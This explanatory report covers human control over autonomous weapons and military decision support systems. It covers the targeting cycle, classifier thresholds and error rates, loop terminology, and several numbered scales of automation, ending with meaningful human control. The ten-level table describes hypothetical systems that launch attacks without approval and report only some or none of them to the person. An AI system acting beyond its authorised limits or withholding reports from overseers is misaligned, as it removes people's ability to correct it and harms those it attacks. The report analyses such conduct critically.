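# Degrees of human control over autonomous weapons and military decision support systems

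## What do autonomous weapons and decision support systems do, and where do people decide?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision support system is software that gathers, sorts or interprets data and offers findings, rankings or recommendations to a person who decides. Armed forces already use both. A land mine is a very simple autonomous weapon. The rapid-firing gun that protects a warship from incoming missiles is also one when it runs in automatic mode. Decision support systems range from map displays to programs that search drone video for vehicles. The US military uses one such system, the Maven Smart System, in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

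Autonomous weapons and decision support systems both do work that people used to do between noticing something and attacking it. Armed forces do this work in a fixed order, called the targeting cycle, which shows what parts a machine can take over.

### The targeting cycle

The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes a slower and a faster version of the targeting cycle. The slower version, deliberate targeting, is for targets that staff have time to plan for, and it has six phases. First, a commander sets objectives. Second, analysts study the enemy's forces and propose targets, intelligence agencies check the evidence, and staff assess whether an attack would comply with the law of war before they rank the targets in one list. Third, planners work out what each available weapon would achieve. Fourth, the commander approves the list, in whole or in part, and assigns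 forces. Fifth, units plan and carry out the missions. Sixth, assessors judge the results.

Dynamic targeting is for whatever turns up too late for the plan. It takes place inside the fifth phase, sometimes within minutes, and has six steps of its own: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers call this the kill chain. (The Air Force released a revision of the publication on 1 May 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), it brings in 50 revised definitions and adds requirements for reducing civilian harm.)

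Take an enemy air defence radar that switches on while aircraft are already in the air. The work divides roughly like this:

| Step | What people do | What software can do | What a weapon can do alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Set priorities and choose where sensors look | Search images and signals for possible targets | Search an area with its own sensors |
| Fix | Confirm what the object is and where it stands | Combine sensor reports, suggest a label, compute a position | Compare a signal or shape with a stored profile |
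| Track | Decide which sensors stay on the object | Follow it and warn when contact breaks | Keep its seeker on the object |
| Target | Check law, orders and likely civilian harm; choose a weapon; obtain approval | Rank targets, estimate damage, propose weapons | Apply limits that people loaded before launch |
| Engage | Confirm that the target is hostile and order the attack | Pass the order and coordinates to the operator | Fire or dive when the profile matches |
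| Assess | Judge the result and decide whether to attack again | Compare images from before and after | Little; many such weapons destroy themselves on impact |

Most of the legal and moral judgement happens in the target step. Staff review the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force), the list of places nobody may strike, and an estimate of the harm to people and property nearby. The Air Force notes that this can be the longest of the six steps, which makes it the obvious place to look for time savings.

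The overall commander can delegate authority to approve a strike to the air commander, who can pass it to the chief of the operations floor. In some cases aircrews receive it, together with criteria for releasing a weapon. Certain sensitive targets need approval from someone above the overall commander. The targeting steps also overlap, since an armed drone that spots a target may find and fix it almost at once. So even without AI, the human decision is spread over several people and moments.

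A weapon that runs from find to engage by itself still does all the physical work listed in the table, but there is no separate target step for this particular radar. People carried out that step earlier for a kind of object in a certain area and period, and the weapon applies the result to whatever it encounters. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that detects and destroys radar emitters, has been able to work this way since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

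### What makes a weapon autonomous

Specialists call selecting and attacking targets the critical functions, and the main definitions of autonomous weapons rest on those two alone. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which sets U.S. policy on these weapons, classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. The directive defines selecting as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for attack. A weapon that an operator watches and can stop still counts as autonomous, and the directive calls it operator-supervised.

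A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. The directive allows it to detect, track and identify potential targets, draw an operator's attention to them, prioritize selected targets, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator still chooses the targets.

The operator's choice can cover a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole model of tank. Just Security describes a case in which this rule is hard to apply. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves open whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, it is hard to say what the operator selected.

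The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same core definition as the U.S. Department of Defense. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) describes a weapon that a person activates, and whose sensors then trigger the attack when heat, shape, speed, a radar signal or some other measurement fits a generalised "target profile". The main difference is that the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, while the Department excludes them from its directive.

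The mechanism matters because it means the person who activates the weapon "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck" (ICRC, 2026), or exactly when and where. Neither definition requires AI, and autonomy in other functions, such as navigation, does not count.

How serious that gap is depends on where people use the weapon. An anti-missile gun on a ship in open water leaves little doubt about what it will hit. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with an operator who can step in. Mines are the main exception. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by Boulanin and Verbruggen for a Swedish peace research institute, identified only one kind of offensive weapon that could find and attack targets by itself. This was the loitering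 munition, a drone that circles over an area until a target appears. People set the time, the area and the category of target beforehand. The ICRC says militaries are now widening both the types of target and the situations in which they use autonomous weapons.

### What decision support systems do

The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons excludes "computerized tools that are designed to aid human decision-making", and the American directive covers only weapons. Neither therefore applies to a program that only proposes targets to an officer, however much the officer relies on it.

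Decision support systems perform tasks that build on one another. Sensor fusion combines radar, video and intercepted signals, so that three reports of one truck appear on the map as one truck. Object recognition labels the truck. Other software scores people or places, for example by how closely a person's phone use resembles that of known fighters. Israel's Lavender is the best-known reported system of this type. A program can use labels and scores to rank targets, then use the ranking to propose courses of action, such as which aircraft should attack which target first.

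Decision support systems can now also summarise text using language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Defense Llama, a system from the American company Scale AI, among tools for command, targeting and the synthesis of reports. The paper's table, based on public information up to 2024, shows that Defense Llama had been demonstrated, while Maven and Lavender were already in service. Scale AI also promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and test several steps of an operation and present options to a commander. According to Just Security, this does not fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories.

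According to Defence Industry Europe, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the 2026 campaign against Iran that AI sifts large amounts of data quickly while humans keep the final authority over strikes. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, are less confident about the human role. They examine reports of Israel's use of such systems since October 2023 and argue that the software has moved into identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can reduce human involvement or even exclude it. Both descriptions can be true of the same operation, since a person may authorise every strike on a list that software largely produced.

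### Scores, thresholds and errors

Much of this software depends on a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. To build one that recognizes missile launchers, engineers collect many images rather than writing rules for what a launcher looks like. People label each image "launcher" or "not launcher", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model then gives each new image a score, say between 0 and 1. A high score means that the image has a lot in common with the launchers in the training set. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that the image shows a launcher only if someone has checked the scores against known cases and found that about 90% of images scored 0.9 were launchers.

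Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software reports a match. The software can flag a bus as a launcher (a false positive) or miss a launcher because it scores too low (a false negative). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Suppose drones photograph 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. The figures are invented, but the pattern is typical of searches for rare things:

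| Threshold | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |
| 0.6 | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |

At the higher threshold the software wrongly flags only 1 in 100 of the other vehicles, but there are so many of them that most of its flags are still wrong. In general, if launchers make up a share *b* of all vehicles, and the software flags a share *s* of the launchers and a share *f* of everything else, the share of correct flags is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator tends to be much larger than the first. Someone who hears that a system is "99 per cent accurate" therefore knows very little about how far to trust a single flag.

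Mathematics cannot determine where the threshold should be, because someone has to judge how to weigh one kind of error against the other. A missed launcher may kill the people it fires at, and a wrongly flagged bus may be full of passengers. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 means accepting more wrong flags to miss fewer launchers, and it raises the number of flags to review from 169 to 585. The officer who later reviews a single flag may have had no part in choosing the threshold.

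Error rates measured in testing also tend not to hold in war. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that automatic target recognition, which dates from the 1970s, deteriorated rapidly in cluttered surroundings and bad weather. Machine learning has greatly improved recognition since then, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a related weakness, brittleness, in which performance can drop sharply when conditions differ from the training data, sometimes in ways that a human would think irrelevant. They give the example of a model trained on forest scenes that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The model can be wrong and still give a high score, so the score may not warn the user. Enemies will also try to cause such failures.

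Scoring people adds a difficulty because membership of an armed group, unlike a launcher, has no distinctive appearance. The Air Force's doctrine separates a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its function in the enemy's system, which analysts often have to infer and sometimes guess. Training labels for membership therefore record someone's earlier inference, and a classifier can reproduce the mistakes in them very consistently.

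### Relying too much, or too little

A recommendation has no effect until a person responds to it, and people can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. It includes acting on wrong advice and missing what the machine did not flag. For example, an analyst who sees no marker over a village might stop looking there and miss a launcher behind the school. Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is at least as reliable as the alternative. For example, an air defence crew might ignore a correct missile warning because of a false alarm the previous week, even though the system's record is better than the crew's own.

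### The same software on either side of the human step

A recognition model that finds launchers in video can send its result to an analyst's screen or to a drone's guidance system, and the calculation may be identical in both cases. According to Just Security, the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision on each target. Procedure and design settings keep the drone semi-autonomous, and a change in either could make it an autonomous weapon. Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, told the news site Task & Purpose that America's adversaries are developing weapons that fire automatically when an AI sensor detects movement.

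A revised US targeting doctrine also allows for a shift to systems in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian news item that relays a Bloomberg report. The stated reasons are the speed of future combat and the progress of adversaries. A Pentagon official added that the technology now in use does not select and attack targets by itself. The official was presumably referring to the newer AI tools, since that description can hardly include the automatic guns on American warships.

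In the launcher example, with the threshold at 0.9, the software wrongly flags 99 vehicles. If the flags go to a screen, an analyst can check each vehicle and may notice that one is a bus, for example. If they go straight to armed drones, the drones can attack any of the 99 vehicles by mistake. An analyst who approves every flag without looking causes the same attacks, even though the system still counts as decision support.

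## How are the degrees of human control described?

Writers on military machines usually describe human control in terms of a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting in which the machine takes part. Engineers and campaigners have also drawn up numbered scales, some with five levels and one with ten. Some scales measure how much of a job the machine does and others measure how much a person can still change, so a weapon's place on one scale does not determine its place on another.

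### In, on and out of the loop

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military robotics, gives the usual definitions in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (War on the Rocks). With a human in the loop, the machine performs a function for a while, then stops and waits for a person before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine performs the whole function by itself, but a person monitors it and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in. For attacks, this means that a person in the loop must approve each one, a person on the loop can stop one that the machine starts, and a person out of the loop can do neither after activation.

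Whether a human is on the loop, the middle category, depends partly on conditions outside the machine. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a definition of on-the-loop weapons as robots that work under an operator who "can override" them. The operator needs a working radio link and enough time to do this. If an enemy jams the link to a supervised drone, the human goes from on the loop to out of it, even though the drone's software has not changed. The operator can also run out of time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds. If an officer needs six of those seconds to notice that a ship's automatic gun has picked the wrong object, four remain to stop the gun.

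Some writers have added more prepositions. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card from a research project with the British defence laboratory Dstl, lists six terms. The three extra ones are "over the loop" (strategic oversight without detailed control), "beside the loop" (person and machine work as partners) and "after the loop" (people review the results). The card's main criticism of all six is that speakers rarely say which loop they mean, which could be the decision to begin an operation, to send one aircraft or to fire one shot. Being in the loop could mean just pressing a button to start an attack, or even programming a weapon for a mission, according to *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP.

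Perhaps for this reason, the phrase is rare in official documents. According to the card, the only promise of a human in the loop in US defence strategy and policy is in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and it covers actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had a finer scale long before the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Robots could not yet do such work alone, so they looked at how a computer could take over parts of the job. Their table of ten levels ran to three pages. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces and criticises the better-known condensed version. The right-hand column below adds an invented example, a search for missile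 launchers in drone video.

| Level | What the computer does | In the launcher search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help | An analyst watches the video unaided |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Software marks every vehicle |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It marks the five likeliest launchers |
| 4 | Suggests one | It marks the likeliest launcher |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It sends a drone to attack once the analyst agrees |
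| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It sends the drone after 30 seconds unless the analyst objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the drone and displays a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It sends the drone and keeps a record |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It sends the drone and reports some attacks |
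| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It sends the drone and reports nothing |

The biggest step for a weapon comes between levels 5 and 6, because from level 6 on an attack goes ahead if the analyst does nothing, whereas up to level 5 it does not. The person is in the loop at levels 1 to 5, on the loop at level 6, and out of the loop at levels 7 to 10. The last four levels differ only in what the person finds out afterwards. That information may matter a good deal when an undersea arm has turned the wrong bolt, but it comes too late for people in a vehicle that has been attacked.

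Johnson and colleagues, who design robots to work in teams with people, argue that the condensed list lost much of the original. Sheridan and Verplank had one column for the human's functions and another for the computer's, with arrows between them. For example, a person might request options, the computer would get them, the person would approve one and the computer would start it. The condensed list describes only the computer's side. The original title also limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step", but later authors applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

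Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. If the computer filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they were, it is hard to say who holds the power, even though gathering options seems a lesser task than choosing among them. This objection matters more for target lists than for undersea robots, because an officer at headquarters may have no other view of the area.

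They also argue that the scale combines two meanings of "autonomy". One is self-sufficiency, or how much a machine can do without help. The other is self-directedness, or how free it is from outside control. A machine that could do a whole task without help, but started only when a person told it to, would be fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second. The size of the task also matters, because almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is small enough.

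Johnson and colleagues would have designers list what the person and the computer need from each other, instead of choosing a level of automation. To approve an action, for example, a person may need the computer's reasons and its level of confidence. The computer may need the person's preferences and constraints. Such a list is less convenient than a number but more useful for deciding what to build. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human factors (how people use technical systems), go further and question whether levels of automation have much predictive value or are useful for design.

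### Four functions, each with its own setting

Sheridan helped revise the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system is described by a profile of four settings. With ten levels per setting, there are 10,000 possible profiles, which may be why people still prefer to use a single number.

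Soldiers use a similar division, the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that a machine's autonomy can vary at each stage of the loop and argues that any thorough ranking should take this into account. For example, software that searches video for launchers may be highly automated in acquiring and analysing information but leave the decision and the attack to people. Averaging the four levels of autonomy would hide this difference, which a commander needs to know.

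A profile can also mislead because the functions affect one another. Suppose the software discards 95 per cent of the video before an analyst sees it. The setting for "deciding" stays low because the analyst alone decides, but only about the remaining 5 per cent. Johnson and colleagues object more generally that the four functions show that activities differ but not how they depend on one another. Parasuraman and colleagues were aware that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, but four separate numbers are a poor way to record that change.

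### Sharkey's five levels for weapons

Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, adapted the engineering research to weapons, writing for states that were discussing them at the United Nations. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sets out five levels of control, with a judgement on each. The last column gives the nearest of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

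| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict | Nearest of the ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal | 1 |
| 2 | A program provides a list of targets and a person chooses which to attack | Could be acceptable, if the person really deliberates | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | 4 and 5 |
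| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | 6 |
| 5 | A program selects a target and starts the attack without a person | Unacceptable | 7 to 10 |

Sharkey merges the four levels that differ only in what the computer reports afterwards, and keeps the distinctions among ways of choosing. The line between levels 2 and 3 is the most contestable. Sharkey rejects level 3 because people who see one proposed target tend not to look for evidence against it (automation bias). But Sharkey warns of the same bias at level 2 when the program ranks its list, since a hurried officer may take the top entry. A ranked list can then have much the same effect as a single proposal. Whether level 2 is acceptable therefore depends on time and attention, which the level's definition does not mention.

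At level 4, an attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes. Sharkey objects that this reverses the law's presumption in favour of protecting civilians. His example is the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war (he gives the year as 2004).

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) borrow the five levels with a small but important change. At their level 4, a program selects and attacks targets under the supervision of a person who can override its choices and abort the attack. They mention no time limit. This definition fits a ship's automatic gun better, because an officer may watch the gun for an hour and halt it at any moment, even during an engagement.

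They also use the scale differently from Sharkey, who judges each level the same way wherever the weapon is. They want "if, then" rules, in which the "if" part covers matters such as where the weapon will operate and how it will perform its task, and the "then" part sets the kind of shared control the law would require for each use. Such rules could allow a level for an anti-missile gun on the open sea and forbid the same level for a drone over a town. Someone who thinks automatic ship defences are tolerable has a reason to prefer the conditional rules, although applying them requires someone to judge correctly which conditions hold.

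### Scharre's three dimensions

Scharre does not propose another set of levels of autonomy. Different authors' levels rarely agree, and the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, abandoned the concept. Scharre says people use "autonomy" for three different things: the relationship between the machine and the person who commands it, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision it takes over. Terms such as "human in the loop" describe only the first of these.

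Systems range in complexity from "automatic" devices with simple mechanical responses, such as tripwires, through "automated" systems that follow more elaborate rules, to machines that learn, with no clear boundaries between them. DiNapoli treats autonomy as a capability that AI enables and mostly uses "autonomy" and "AI" interchangeably. This is convenient when writing about new systems, but a land mine has no intelligence, and no human is in the loop when it detonates.

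The third dimension, the task a machine performs, distinguishes a weapon such as a mine, which kills people, from an appliance such as a toaster. The two score alike on the first two dimensions because both use a simple mechanical switch and work without a person once somebody has activated them.

Scharre concludes that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term for a machine as a whole. People choose the destination of a self-driving car and the mission of a military drone, so these machines are autonomous only in certain functions. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, make the same point about military AI and ask for a statement of which functions are autonomous and within what limits. This objection does not apply to the definitions of an autonomous weapon in the US directive and the ICRC's paper, because both specify the relevant functions.

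The three dimensions do not yield a ranking, and Scharre does not want one. This is a drawback for anyone drafting a rule that has to set a threshold. One dimension can also change without the others changing. For example, better image recognition can make a weapon more complex while an operator approves exactly the same decisions as before.

### Annett and Giordano's five levels

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, published a two-part essay in April 2026 on how a person's role changes as AI takes over more functions. In the first part, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), the person begins as the decision-maker, then supervises options that software has already filtered, and finally has influence mainly beforehand, through design, programming and authorisation. The second part divides this change into five levels, which the table gives in shortened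 form.

| Level | What the system does | Human role | Main risk | Engagement required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in data-driven outputs | Interpret and check the outputs |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes courses of action | Keeps primary authority but relies on AI | Fewer options in view and early bias | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
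| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set bounds | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring; machine-driven action comes to seem normal | Fixed points for intervention and compulsory reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within a defined set of missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Responsibility spreads over the system's life cycle | Built-in ethical constraints and clear accountability |
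| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Has strategic oversight, away from the moment of action | Unclear responsibility and command; escalation | Institutional control, testing before use, limits in doctrine |

Unlike Sharkey's scale, which begins with a person deliberating about a target, this one begins with AI already in use, so it has no level for unaided judgement. However, it separates two levels that would both be described as "in the loop". A person decides at levels 1 and 2, but at level 2 the software's ranking and framing already affect how the person sees the situation before deliberation starts.

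The table assigns each level a machine function, a human role and a risk, but these three do not always change together. An analyst can accept the output of a level 1 tool without checking it, and a careful commander can set tight limits on a level 4 weapon. Annett and Giordano partly acknowledge this when they write that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. They also want commanders to adjust the level to the mission. The essay is a proposal and does not measure the mental effects it assigns to each level, so it is better read as a list of things to check than as a finding about how operators behave.

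### Integration, management and oversight

A simpler description divides the changing human role into three stages. In integration, people decide each case with help from machines. In management, people assign tasks to machines and limit what the machines may do. In oversight, people watch machines that operate on their own.

| | Integration | Management | Oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person | Decides each case | Sets the task, area, time and type of target | Watches for faults and steps in |
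| The machine | Searches, sorts and suggests, then waits | Carries out the task and chooses the means, sometimes the target | Starts, changes and ends its own tasks |
| Machines per person | Often one or fewer | Several | Many |
| Loop | In | In for the assignment, on or out for each attack | On, or out if nobody can react in time |
| Sheridan and Verplank | 2 to 5 | 6 to 10, within limits that a person set | 6 to 10 |
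| Sharkey | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Annett and Giordano | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5, though the human role resembles level 3 |

The two older numbered scales barely distinguish management from oversight, because they grade only the choice of a target and do not record whether a person assigned the mission. Annett and Giordano's scale does record this, but it places the supervisor before the person who only authorises beforehand, whereas here the person who assigns tasks comes before the one who watches.

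A force that moves from integration to management mainly loses a human judgement about each individual target. An officer who sends ten drones to hunt radars has judged that radars in that area are lawful targets today, but has not looked at the particular radar that a drone finds beside a clinic. In exchange, the officer can direct more machines, even when radio links fail.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) contrasts direct supervision of a weapon with mission orders, which armies have long used to give subordinates a goal and limits while letting them choose the method. The paper finds that such orders suit machines well, provided someone can put the commander's intent and constraints into a form the machine can act on. Human subordinates can fill gaps in an order from their understanding of what the commander would want. The paper accepts that a machine can build a working model of the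 mission but cannot share that understanding as a person does, so the commander has to foresee more of the exceptions and cover them in the order.

Military plans have long called for each person to supervise more machines. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) describes the Pentagon's aim at the time, which was for one supervisor with a suite of automation to do the work of two or three people and run several vehicles instead of one. Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems and found that existing displays did not meet the needs of existing tasks. Earlier attempts to give each operator more vehicles, including one with Predator drones, had limited success. They noted that adding software to watch the other software, though tempting, would give the supervisor one more system to monitor.

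Under management, the attention each drone needs limits how many one person can handle. If each drone needs one minute of attention and can then be left alone for nine, one person can handle at most ten, and only if no two need attention at once. Under oversight, one person could handle many more if the only work were answering requests for help. A thousand drones that each send one request in a hundred hours produce only ten requests an hour. But the person is there to notice the faults that drones do not report, which this calculation leaves out.

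When a force moves from management to oversight, a human also no longer decides to begin the operation. A manager has to assign a mission before any drone takes off, whereas the machines under an overseer carry on unless the overseer intervenes. This is the change between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale, applied to a whole operation.

In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, nearly all participants regarded a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop. One participant thought operators in the energy industry could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. The exception was a defence surveillance project, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions and so rules out the shift however good the technology becomes.

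Weapons did not develop in that order either. Mines took people out of the loop long before any software ranked targets, and the Harpy attacked radars decades before Lavender. Armed forces first adopted the most independent machines for narrow tasks, such as hitting anything that emits a certain radar signal, and got help with harder judgements later. The stages are therefore ordered by how far the person is removed from the act, and a force may start at any of them.

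The stages can also coexist. A warship's officers might choose targets ashore from a list compiled by software (integration) while four drones search areas the officers have assigned (management) and the ship's gun is in automatic mode against missiles (oversight). Someone can change the gun's stage within seconds by turning a switch. Different people can also be at different stages with the same weapon. Just Security describes human control as a series of judgements by developers, commanders and operators over a system's life, and Annett and Giordano's 2025 model likewise gives designers, commanders and field supervisors separate duties over the same system.

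### A missile, a radar hunter and a target list on every scale

Three systems show how far the scales can diverge. The first is the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. According to the Dstl project's training card, the pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The second is a loitering munition, such as the Harpy, that hunts radars. The third is a program that searches drone video and lists possible targets for an officer to approve.

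| Scale | Missile at a chosen aircraft | Radar-hunting munition | Target-list program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop | In at launch, out afterwards | In for the mission; on or out for the attack | In |
| Ten levels, for the choice of target | 1 or 2 | 7 to 10, or 6 with a veto | 2 to 5 |
| Acquiring information | Shared | Machine | Machine |
| Analysing it | Mostly the pilot | Machine | Machine |
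| Deciding on the target | Pilot | Machine, within limits set before launch | Officer, from the machine's list |
| Acting | Machine | Machine | People, or a weapon on their order |
| Sharkey | 1, with a doubt | 5, or 4 with a veto | 2 or 3 |
| Scharre: complexity | Rule-based | Rule-based | Often a learned model |
| Scharre: task taken over | Interception | Selection and attack | Search and ranking |
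| Annett and Giordano | Nearest to 3 | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| US directive | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Not covered |
| Stage | Integration | Management | Integration |

The missile can correctly be described as having a human in the loop or as having none, depending on which part of the attack the loop covers. The pilot decides to fire, but the missile steers itself on the final approach. Its level on Sharkey's scale is in doubt because the full description of level 1 also requires a means of quickly suspending the attack and awareness of the target area at the time. A pilot who sees a distant aircraft only as a mark on a radar screen may have deliberated and still not meet those requirements.

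All three loop terms can be correct for the munition. A person chose the area, the hours and the type of radar and launched it, so a person is in the loop for the mission. For the attack, the operator is on the loop if a link lets them call off the dive, and out of the loop if there is no link. The word "select" is similarly ambiguous. Heller (2023) counts Russia's Lancet drone among the weapons that can attack autonomously, since it circles a predetermined area and engages "a preselected target" without human intervention. If that means one particular vehicle that an operator picked out, the US directive would class the drone as semi-autonomous. If it means any vehicle of a certain type, the weapon itself selects the target.

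The term "human in the loop" covers both the missile and the list program, though they divide the work in nearly opposite ways. With the missile, a person does most of the judging and the machine acts, while with the list program, the machine does most of the sifting and people act.

In the search described in the first section, drones photographed 10,000 vehicles and the software flagged 169 of them. An officer who reviews every flag is in the loop for those 169 vehicles. The software rejected the other 9,831, including 30 real launchers, without a human decision about any of them. If the program shows only its top 20 and the officer picks one to attack, the choice has gone from 10,000 vehicles to one, which takes about 13 halvings (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3). The program has done about nine of them and the officer about four. The halvings are not equally hard, since many of the discarded vehicles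 were surely ordinary cars. The officer can still refuse all 20, but cannot choose a launcher that the program ranked twenty-first.

The program would be at level 2 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale if it showed all 10,000 vehicles. It is at level 3 with 20 vehicles, and it would be at level 4 with a single proposal and at level 5 if the officer's approval also launched the weapon. Across these levels, Sharkey's verdict would change from "could be acceptable" to "unacceptable". The loop term would stay the same, because it means only that a person approves the attack. It would stay the same even if the officer had only the program's output to go on, a situation in which Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* warns that oversight may be illusory.

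## What makes human control real rather than nominal?

An officer who approves a target based only on the program's output takes part in the attack but hardly controls it. The officer lacks what is usually called meaningful human control, which requires human involvement in the use of force to be informed, effective and accountable, not merely formal. Writers disagree about what such control involves, and most of all about when a person must exercise it.

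### Where the phrase comes from

Article 36, a British campaign group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in response to a minister's promise to the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires on the basis of its own sensors. The ministry said this would be legal if the control system properly assessed the rules of war. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, so a promise of control in that sense would not rule anything out.

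The group asked for three things in each individual attack. The people who plan and carry out the attack need to know about the target area, why a particular object has been proposed as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. One attack may hit several objects, but control is no longer meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

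Article 36 (2016) later based meaningful human control on the premises that people broadly reject machines that apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not really control anything. The group treats "meaningful" as a placeholder, since "appropriate" or "sufficient" would leave the same details to settle. This openness probably helped the phrase spread, but it also caused confusion. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that many people dropped the words "over individual attacks". Those words matter because a commander who decides when to switch on a weapon controls the weapon but may have no say over any particular attack.

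### Horowitz and Scharre's three components

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, examine weapons that armed forces already use to work out what makes human control meaningful. They begin with a person in a room who must press a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb comes on. This person fires every shot but has no meaningful control over any of them. A pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also relies on what a machine displays, but combines it with knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the wider situation to judge whether the shot is lawful.

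From such cases they derive three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

None of these requires full awareness of the target area or a means of stopping the attack, both of which Sharkey's committee demanded. Horowitz and Scharre reply that commanders have lacked a perfect live view of their targets since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a person who throws a rock cannot stop it after letting go.

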